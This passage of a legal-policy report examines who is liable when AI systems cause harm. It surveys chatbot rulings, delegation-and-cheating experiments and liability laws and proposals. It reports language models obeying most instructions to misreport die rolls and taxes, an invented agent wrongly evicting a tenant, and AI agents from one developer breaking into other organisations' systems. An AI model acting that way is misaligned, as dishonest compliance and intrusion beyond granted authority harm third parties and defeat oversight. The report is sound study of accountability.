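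The Munich judges were less receptive to Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. They answered that being able to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Walters's case differs because the reader was a journalist who soon knew that the output was false, and because Walters needed to prove fault, while the publisher in the Munich case did not.

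The *Moffatt* decision leaves open the possibility that a notice might have changed the outcome, because Rivers found that customers had no reason to think the chatbot less reliable than the rest of the website. A warning beside the answer, with a link to the binding policy, would have given Moffatt a reason to check. A general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen should count for less. Air Canada could have tested its chatbot against its single bereavement policy, whereas a general-purpose chatbot answers questions on every subject. If 100,000 customers each spent three minutes checking the chatbot's answers, they would spend 5,000 hours in total to catch an error that the airline could have corrected once.

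## Experiments on delegation, blame and cheating

Air Canada failed to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, but the few disputes that reach a judge are a poor guide to whether such excuses usually work. Economists and psychologists have run controlled experiments to test two claims: that people blame a wrongdoer less when he has delegated the decision, and that people are more likely to do wrong when they can delegate. The evidence supports both claims fairly well when the delegate is another person. When the delegate is a machine, the evidence that delegation encourages cheating is stronger than the evidence that it reduces blame.

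### Hiring someone to be selfish

The dictator game is a standard test of fairness in which one player receives some money and decides alone how much to share with another. Many players share something even though nothing forces them to. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, let players make this choice themselves or hire an agent to make it, over repeated rounds. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

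The players tended to choose the agents who gave the least. A player could therefore get a greedy result without thinking of himself as greedy, and the agent could feel that he was only carrying out a client's wishes.

### Whom the victims punished

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting the victims take money from whomever they held responsible. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B nine points each and the two receivers one point each. In some sessions A could also hand the choice to B, who had to make it. One receiver, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

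In a variant of the game, A could delegate to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| What happened | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated, and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die version: A chose the unfair split | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die version: A delegated, and the die picked the unfair split | 2.98 | 0.68 |

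Delegating to B was A's most profitable move. About 40% of B players chose the unfair split, which left A with an average of 7.69 points (9 − 1.31). The other 60% chose the fair split, which left A with 4.76. A could expect about 5.93 points from delegating, against 4.80 from being fair and 4.73 from being openly unfair. Only 17% of A players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when receivers could, so avoiding punishment was a strong motive.

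In a version with ten rounds, receivers kept sparing the delegators, and the share of A players who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Unlike agency laundering, this did not require A to hide anything. The receivers knew exactly what A had done, and most of the points they took away still came from B.

When receivers could punish in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, unfair splits were about as common with the option to delegate (39% of groups) as without it (38%). Hamman and colleagues found that delegation made outcomes worse, perhaps because their players could select a selfish agent, while Bartling and Fischbacher assigned the agent, B, at random. A company that buys software is more like Hamman's players, because it can compare products before choosing one.

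Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for responsibility, which predicted the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions. Each player's responsibility is his share of the total rise in the probability of the unfair result. Suppose that before anyone moves, receivers expect a 30% chance of an unfair split. A delegates to B, who is 40% likely to choose the unfair split. B then chooses it. A has raised the probability by 10 percentage points and B by 60, so A bears one-seventh of the responsibility.

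If A uses a die with the same odds, A bears all the responsibility, because the formula assigns none to chance. By that reasoning, a company that hands its decisions to a program should keep all the blame. But receivers took about two-thirds as many points from A players who used the die, knowing its odds, as from those who chose the unfair split themselves.

Blame can also fall on someone who had no real choice, as in a moral crumple zone. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites an experiment in which delegators shifted blame to a delegate who was effectively powerless.

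### Telling a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether people cheat more when they delegate to machines. They paid American participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls on a screen, and reporting them honestly earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

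Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to instruct a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly inflated or always six | About 50% |
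| A broad goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat, a participant who wrote rules had to state the lie, while one who set a goal could leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from dishonesty without seeing themselves as dishonest. They had not expected explicit rules to reduce honesty too.

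The figure for broad goals probably overstates how many people meant to lie. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so random choices would have counted as honest about 14% of the time, nearly the observed rate. Some participants who chose a middle setting may have thought it a reasonable compromise. Relabelling the ends of the dial gave similar results but did not remove this problem. Still, any setting above the lowest told the program to inflate the total, whatever the participant intended. A manager who tells a system to "increase savings" may also be unsure what he has asked it to do.

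In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did so under each method. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate when the instructions were vague, as they would if they were looking for cover, but the rate was no higher.

### Machines that obey and people who refuse

Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from the chatbot than from the human. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. There they asked for slightly more cheating from the machine, wanting it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for the human.

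Human delegates obeyed instructions to cheat much less often than AI models did. The researchers recruited 975 other people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money. Across the two tasks, humans obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while AI models obeyed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. In a further die-roll test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98% of the requests, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%.

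Of 1,000 instructions to cheat, people would carry out 250 to 400 and AI models 600 to 950. Replacing staff with software can therefore increase wrongdoing even if managers don't become less honest. An employee who refuses can also testify later about what the company asked for.

The researchers tried three warnings to make the models refuse to cheat: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the warnings. In the die-roll task, the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the outright ban came at the end of the user's message. Warnings in that position also worked well in the tax task, except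 with Llama.

This safeguard is hard to use in practice because someone has to foresee the particular wrong and forbid it by name, and a user who wants to cheat will not add the ban himself. The deployer would have to add it automatically, but has little reason to if it benefits from the cheating. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for the models companies use in late 2026. The three newer ones were harder to restrain than GPT-4, so later models are not necessarily safer in this respect.

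In a supplementary study, participants chose a human or a machine delegate after seeing the delegates' past reports. They preferred dishonest delegates of either kind, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a company choosing between vendors, and its results agree with Hamman and colleagues' findings on hired agents.

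Delegating to machines does not always make people more selfish. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups had to put enough money into a common fund or risk losing what their members had kept, and delegation led to more cooperation. A selfish player in that game endangers his own money too, whereas a landlord or insurer that takes too much mostly harms other people. The die-roll and tax tasks are therefore the better comparison for the cases in this field.

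### Blame for those who use machines

In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, victims could blame another person. Feier and colleagues tested whether delegators escape punishment when the delegate is a machine. At a German university, 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide if another participant got a bonus. Some could delegate to a fellow participant and others to an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many errors as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

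| Type of delegate and result | Average reward if she used her own answers | Average reward if she delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Machine, failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |
| Human, success | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 |
| Machine, success | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 |

Only the difference after a machine's failure was statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. The evidence for this is weak. The test only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.041), and the difference was about 44 euro cents. The researchers compared delegating with not delegating within each group, but did not report a test of whether delegating to a machine gave a larger advantage than delegating to a human. Delegators to machines also earned somewhat more after success. That gap could be chance, but it may mean that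 participants thought well of people who used the algorithm, whatever the result. The researchers call for replication.

Participants did not exploit the leniency either. When the delegate was a machine, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a human, a difference that could easily be chance. People who expected to have made more mistakes were more likely to delegate, which helped the person whose bonus was at stake. In an earlier experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp, described by Feier and colleagues, people who shared a selfish decision with a machine did not differ significantly in guilt or perceived responsibility from those who shared it with a person.

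Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies for *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants read about a company whose hiring process marked women down, a story based on an algorithm that Amazon developed and scrapped. Some read that a human resources specialist had marked the women down, and others that an algorithm had. Those who read about the algorithm were less outraged and less inclined to hold the company responsible, mainly because they thought prejudice was less likely to be the motive. In the final study, they were also less likely to find the company legally liable.

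In the study that examined its cause, the effect on outrage was small. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their outrage at 5.52 for the algorithm and 5.85 for the human. The gap was not significant among the first 480 people, so the researchers recruited another 480, as they had preregistered. Both ratings are high, so the algorithm was far from a complete excuse. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83, practically the same as for the human, when participants learned that its programmers worked for a firm known for treating women badly, and fell to 4.96 when the firm had a good record on equality.

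Expertise did not remove the effect. In a sample of Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI were, if anything, less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) describes an experiment on advice rather than delegation. People punished selfish choices more leniently if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more harshly if the advice had been generous. Whether the advice came from AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, but participants thought selfish people who followed AI advice were more responsible than those who followed human advice.

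This arrangement resembles human sign-off because the person keeps the final decision. The result is unfavorable for an employee who approves a program's recommendation, since observers may excuse the employee somewhat for following it, but no more than for following a colleague's advice.

The findings on blame conflict less than they seem to. Observers were lenient when a machine made the decision and they had no reason to suspect anyone's motives. The leniency disappeared when they had evidence about the people behind the machine, and largely disappeared when a person was left in charge of the final choice. Delegating a decision to software may therefore do little to weaken the case of a plaintiff who can show what the deployer wanted from it.

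### From cents to companies

These experiments involved small sums, and most participants acted alone. A company considering a pricing or claims system may stand to gain millions and can ask a lawyer. Lawyers may warn against a system, as they did with Robodebt, or approve it, as they reportedly did with Cigna's PxDx.

Nobody in the die-roll study faced a penalty for lying, so it measures conscience more than fear of liability. Bartling and Fischbacher found that people delegated to avoid punishment, but they delegated to other people, not machines. Neither Feier and colleagues nor Köbis and colleagues found that people sought out machines for protection. The experiments therefore make it plausible that a firm would adopt software to escape liability, but they do not show that any firm has. Köbis and colleagues cite rent-setting software as a real example of unlawful price fixing, but the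 RealPage cases have produced no verdict to that effect.

Punishment in the laboratory also differs from a court's decision because a judge must apply rules, and neither a non-delegable duty nor a disparate-impact claim depends on how angry people are. Leniency could still affect a jury, a regulator deciding which complaints to pursue, or a victim deciding whether to complain.

Participants in these experiments knew who had delegated, what the alternatives were and that someone had suffered. Outside the laboratory, people who deploy algorithms may escape blame more easily, because many victims never find out that the decision was delegated.

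### The case that algorithms make wrongdoing easier to prove

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager accused of rejecting women can lie about his reasons, and may not know them, since people often make up explanations after the fact. Nobody can rerun his decision with one detail changed, but an investigator with access to a screening program can submit the same application twice, once with a man's details and once with a woman's, and compare the results.

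Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can tell what such a program will do by reading its code, but they think this matters little because an investigator can run the program and study how its makers built it. They distinguish the "screener", which scores each applicant, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from past data. People choose what the trainer should predict, which data it learns from and which facts about applicants it may use. Bias is most likely to enter through these choices, all of which can leave a record.

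Suppose a company's screening algorithm invites 30% of men and 18% of women to interview for a sales job, a gap of 12 percentage points. The company trained it to predict managers' past ratings of staff. An investigator retrains it to predict actual sales, and the gap falls to seven points, so five points came from the choice of what to predict. She then removes information about career breaks, and the gap falls to four, so that input accounted for three. The remaining four points reflect other differences between the applicants or their records. These shares can depend on the order in which she makes the changes, but no one could run a similar test on a manager's memory.

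The argument depends on several conditions, including that the investigator has access to the program itself and its training data, not just documents about it. The patients suing UnitedHealth won access to documents about its forecasting tool but not to the code, rules or data, so they can investigate motive but cannot run the experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

An investigator also needs the software version that made the decision, the inputs it used and a log of any human overrides. Someone must have kept these records, because a vendor may update its software many times before a lawsuit begins. Even complete records can lack a key fact, such as applicants' ages in the Workday case.

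Finally, the law has to require all this, because a company that expects its records to be used against it has a reason to keep fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store every component of an algorithm, including training data, and to make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Their thesis is therefore mainly a proposal for regulation, and the cases so far only partly meet its conditions.

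Records of delegation to a machine may be better evidence of what a program did than of what anyone intended. Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. This is clearly true of explicit rules, since an instruction to report a six regardless of the die roll is close to a written confession. But the least honesty came when people set a dial between accuracy and profit, and that setting would record only that someone preferred profit. A company can reply, as UnitedHealth has, that seeking profit is normal business.

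Better proof also does not settle who should answer for the harm. The receivers in Zurich had a perfect record of A's choice and still mostly punished B. When the delegate is a program, there is no B to punish, so the plaintiff's success depends on whether the law holds the person who delegated liable for what the program did.

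## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: laws and proposals

A program has no money, so when it harms someone, either a person or company pays or the victim bears the loss. Most of the software in the earlier cases recommended a rent, scored an applicant or flagged a claim. An AI agent can also act on its conclusions, and several companies may have helped build and run it.

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A company that manages apartments uses an AI agent to collect rent, write to tenants and run the buildings' systems. It licenses the agent from a vendor, which built it on a language model from a third company, the model developer. In January the agent misreads a bank record and concludes that a tenant has stopped paying. It cancels her lease, deactivates her key and turns off the heating. A pipe then freezes and bursts.

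The tenant loses $40,000: $18,000 in higher rent for the 18 months left on her lease, $12,000 for hotels, $4,000 for moving and $6,000 for belongings that the water ruined. Her simplest claim is against the landlord, because she can sue for breach of the lease without proving that anyone was careless. If the landlord is bankrupt, however, she has to seek the money from the three companies behind the decision.

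### What she could recover under ordinary law

| Route | Defendant | What she must prove | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Manager | It was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent, and this caused her loss | $40,000 or nothing |
| Negligence | Vendor or model developer | The same, and a duty to a stranger | $6,000 or nothing |
| Vicarious liability | Manager | A careless employee | Nothing |
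| Product liability | Vendor, perhaps the model developer | The software is a product and was defective | $6,000 or nothing |
| Strict liability | Any of the three | An abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting | Nothing |

The tenant's best claim is that the manager was careless. Suppose the agent cancels 200 leases a year and gets five wrong, each costing the tenant $40,000. For $50 a case, or $10,000 a year, a clerk could check every cancellation against the payment records and prevent $200,000 of harm. A manager that skipped this check looks careless, even though nobody could have known which five cancellations would be wrong. If the manager took sensible precautions and the error still happened, the tenant gets nothing.

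The figure is $6,000 because courts are reluctant to make careless companies and manufacturers compensate strangers for purely financial losses. The rent, hotels and moving costs are losses of this kind, while the ruined belongings are property damage.

If a careless clerk had cancelled the lease, the tenant would have recovered the full $40,000 under vicarious liability. But if the manager were strictly liable for every harm the agent caused, a tenant who really had stopped paying would also be compensated for losing her lease, and she might have lost as much. A strict rule for this kind of agent therefore has to define which cancellations are wrongful.

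### California removes one excuse

In California, none of the three companies can defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars this defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, which includes the model developer, the vendor and the manager.

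In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), legislative analysts knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, though defendants such as Air Canada had tried it. The bill's sponsors did not want to wait decades while companies tested it in court.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would use the bill to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that a defendant may still raise any other defence, dispute causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

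The foreseeability defence still allows much of the same excuse. The manager cannot argue that the agent cancelled the lease autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected a well-tested agent to do so. The tenant would have to show that such errors were foreseeable, for example from the manager's record of five wrongful cancellations a year.

Blaming the vendor would help the manager less. In California, each defendant liable for the same financial loss can be made to pay all of it. A careless manager would therefore owe the tenant $40,000 and could then seek a share from a careless vendor.

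The tenant still has to prove every part of her claim. The law firm Baker Botts fairly calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The law stops companies from using an argument that had not yet worked, and it does not help a plaintiff who cannot show carelessness.

### Europe makes proof easier but leaves out financial loss

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, helps claimants with proof. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market from that date. All software counts as a product, except free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

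If the tenant lived in the EU, she could sue the vendor as the agent's manufacturer. She could also sue the model developer if its model was a component that made the agent defective. The directive would not normally cover the manager, but the manager would count as a manufacturer if it presented the agent as its own product, built it for its own use or substantially modified it. A manager that puts its own brand on a licensed agent may therefore be liable too.

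She must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive gives her several advantages:

- **Evidence.** Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Obvious malfunction.** The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Cutting off the heating of a tenant who has paid her rent might qualify.
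- **Complexity.** If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company may rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the company controlled the product. But it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, and it remains liable for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply safety updates.

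The directive's weakness is that it covers only some losses. These are death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property that is not used only for work; the destruction of private data; and losses that follow from any of these. The tenant could claim for her belongings, and for treatment and lost earnings if the eviction made her ill, but not for her $34,000 in rent, hotels and moving costs.

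The limit also matters for agents that handle money. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause, and points out that the directive does not cover lost money.

Many countries are late in writing the EU's new Product Liability Directive into national law. Hungary finished in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists five countries, including Spain and Portugal, with no known public progress by the summer of 2026. On December 4 Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a tenant in a late country may have to rely on the old rules.

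### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Because it did not limit claims to injury and property damage, it might have helped the tenant recover her financial losses where national law allowed them. The help would have been modest, since she would still have had to prove fault, and courts could have demanded evidence only about systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which do not include those that manage private tenancies.

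The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw little prospect that governments would agree, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Her argument is a weak reason for withdrawal, because without the directive each country keeps its own rules on fault and proof.

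Members of the European Parliament reopened the question in October 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but a fine does not compensate a tenant. Members are not split strictly by party. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, includes the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

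### Naming the responsible party in advance

Some American states have ruled out the AI itself as a defendant. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny AI legal personhood, and Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. These laws protect the tenant from being left with a claim against an AI that has no money to pay her. They do not determine which of the three companies has to pay, and they change little for now because no court has treated an AI system as a person.

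Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more useful because it requires a responsible party to be named before anything goes wrong. For a self-driving car to be authorised, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. The regulator must be satisfied that this company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is of good repute and financially sound. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives. This protects that person from becoming a moral crumple zone, although a test car such as Uber's would not have had this authorisation.

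An earlier statute, from 2018, covers compensation for injured people. The car's insurer pays them and can then recover the cost from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the camera, the software or the map.

A similar scheme for apartment management would require one company to register as responsible for the agent and to carry insurance. The tenant could then claim $40,000 from the insurer, which would try to recover the money from the manager, vendor or model developer. But thousands of firms can assemble an office agent in an afternoon, so a regulator could not examine each one at length, as it can with a few models of car. The British approach would therefore be practical only for a limited group of agents, such as those with the power to end a tenancy or stop a benefit.

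### Bills in Congress

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle who pays by federal statute. Bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee makes every AI system a "covered product" and defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates one. Harmed people could sue the developer in federal court over a defective design or an inadequate warning. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the tenant could claim all $40,000 from the vendor if she proved a defect. The manager would take on a developer's liability mainly if it had substantially changed the agent or deliberately misused it.

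Later proposals focus on the companies that make the most powerful models. The CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer. The wrongful cancellation looks like such an action, so the model developer might be liable to the tenant if its model was advanced enough for the draft to cover. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

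Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, by contrast, would protect developers from lawsuits over tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, in return for disclosing how they trained and tested those tools. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* calls this arrangement "transparency as the price of limited liability". The arrangement makes sense if the professional checks the output, which Cigna's physicians reportedly did not do. The act would probably not protect the vendor in the tenant's case, since no professional came between the agent and her.

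### The dispute over state law

Congress could also take away the protections that state law already gives people harmed by AI agents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A September 2026 Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

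The best argument for a federal rule is that developers release one model nationwide and cannot build fifty versions of it. The policy analyst Dean Ball relies on this argument in a draft statute, in which he criticises a "patchwork" of state rules on how developers design, train and test models. But Ball would keep state authority over how people use AI, along with state contract law and common law, including negligence, so the tenant's claim against the manager would survive. It is less clear whether AB 316 would survive, because it governs lawsuits over the use of AI but was written specifically for AI.

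The effect of any override therefore depends heavily on its exact wording. Congress's broad language on Medicare Advantage removed most of the state claims against UnitedHealth and gave patients no federal right to damages in their place. An override paired with a federal duty of care that only a regulator could enforce would do the same to the tenant. According to Transformer, none of the three main AI safety bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

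### Treating the agent like an employee

Several scholars would let the tenant sue much as she could if a clerk had made the mistake.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin consider how to apply laws that depend on intent to AI agents. A landlord who evicts someone in bad faith often owes extra damages, but an AI agent acts in neither good faith nor bad faith. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts judge such systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, or presume that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. The people and companies that design and use the systems would be responsible, and no company could lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

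Choosing the benchmark is difficult. If clerks wrongly cancel three leases out of 200 and the best software wrongly cancels one, an agent that wrongly cancels two is reasonable compared with the clerks but careless compared with the software. Presuming intent also treats a company whose software misread a bank record the same as one that wanted to drive tenants out, so the presumption is better suited to compensation than to punishment.

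Mihailis Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes extending vicarious liability directly to algorithms. A corporation would "employ" an algorithm when it has substantial control over it and gets substantial benefits from it, and would be liable for the algorithm's wrongs as it is for an employee's. The manager set the agent's tasks and saved on wages, so she would probably owe the tenant $40,000 if a clerk who did the same thing would have been careless. This would be true even if she did not know how the software worked.

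Diamantis also argues that some corporations have noticed the loophole and are automating partly to limit their liability. There is little evidence of that motive in the cases, but his remedy does not depend on it. A better objection to the remedy is that a manager may be unable to correct a vendor's model, whereas an employer can retrain or dismiss a clerk. His test partly answers this, because a vendor that keeps control of the agent and profits from it could also count as an employer. The tenant might then have two defendants, each saying the other was in control.

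Noam Kolt is more cautious about the analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others, describes the problems well. An agent may know things its principal does not, use discretion badly or fail to serve the principal's interests. But the usual remedies are pay, supervision and punishment. A program does not respond to bonuses or lawsuits, and a supervisor cannot follow thousands of decisions an hour that nobody can fully explain.

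In the tenant's case, if the manager told the agent only to "reduce unpaid rent", nobody may be able to establish why it chose her. Kolt therefore also wants new technical and legal arrangements that let outsiders see which agents are operating and for whom, and that hold the right company liable. He explains why the old remedies fail more convincingly than he explains how to divide the $40,000.

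### One rule or three

Beckers and Teubner reject a single rule for every kind of software. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, divide the cases by how people and machines work together:

| Situation | Their example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Someone delegates a task to an autonomous program | An investor lost over $20 million in a day after a broker used a trading program | The user alone |
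| People and software work so closely together that nobody can say which of them erred | Journalists and software analyse leaked documents and accuse the wrong person | Everyone in the network, starting with the producer |
| Many programs react to one another | The 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market | A fund that the industry pays for |

The tenant's case fits the first situation. She would have to show that the manager delegated the decision, that the agent acted wrongfully in a way its programmers could not foresee or explain, and that this breached a legal duty and caused her loss. The manager would then owe the full $40,000, because the rule follows ordinary contract and negligence law and so covers financial loss.

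Beckers and Teubner argue against strict liability because it would make the operator pay for risks that programmers or manufacturers created, and for every loss the program causes, lawful or not. They also reject full legal personhood for algorithms, but would give a program enough legal capacity to act for its user. A Utah court might be unable to recognize that capacity, but it could still hold the user liable.

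Companies could exploit the boundaries between these situations. Suppose a clerk glances at each cancellation and clicks "approve". The manager could argue that the clerk and the agent decided together, which would move the case to the second situation and make the vendor the main target. The vendor, however, has an incentive to sell an agent that works alone, because only its customer would then be liable. If the vendor did pay, it could recover from the others according to how much each controlled the system and gained from it. If the shares were 50% for the vendor, 30% for the manager and 20% for the model developer, they would end up paying $20,000, $12,000 and $8,000.

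The requirement that programmers could not have foreseen or explained the error also excludes simple software. Robodebt's arithmetic was easy to explain, so its victims would have to rely on other rules.

### Strict liability for the most powerful models

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the law should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. More unusually, he would allow punitive damages, even if the developer acted without malice, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of harm too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover.

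Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so it has reason to treat the risk as an expected loss of only $1 million. If the same flaw is also expected to cause 20 smaller accidents, courts could restore most of the missing incentive to prevent harm by adding about $5 million in punitive damages for each accident.

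The calculation requires a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. The Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $5 million is 125 times the tenant's loss. Her case would qualify only if it exposed the same underlying flaw, such as an agent that ignores limits on its authority, and not if the agent had merely misread a bank record.

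Interest in strict liability grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Porcaro (2026) in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He argues that American law already has a suitable category, ultrahazardous activity, because some of the risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions a developer takes. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over the attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

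In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control because, according to the institute's summary, they "can't prove what they can't see."

The tenant's $40,000 loss is not a catastrophe, so that bill would not help her, but a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute might. It would classify AI models as products, treat their developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model, and let courts hold several companies in the chain liable for the whole loss. She would still depend on her state's product liability law, which may exclude financial loss.

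### When the company running the agent has no money

A person who wins a lawsuit can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. Suppose the manager sets up a subsidiary with $10,000 in the bank to run the agent. Five wrongful cancellations a year produce $200,000 in claims, but the subsidiary cannot lose more than $10,000, so paying a clerk $10,000 a year to check the cancellations would save it nothing. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and stricter liability does not change its incentives. Courts can sometimes make the owners pay, but they rarely do so solely because a company had little money.

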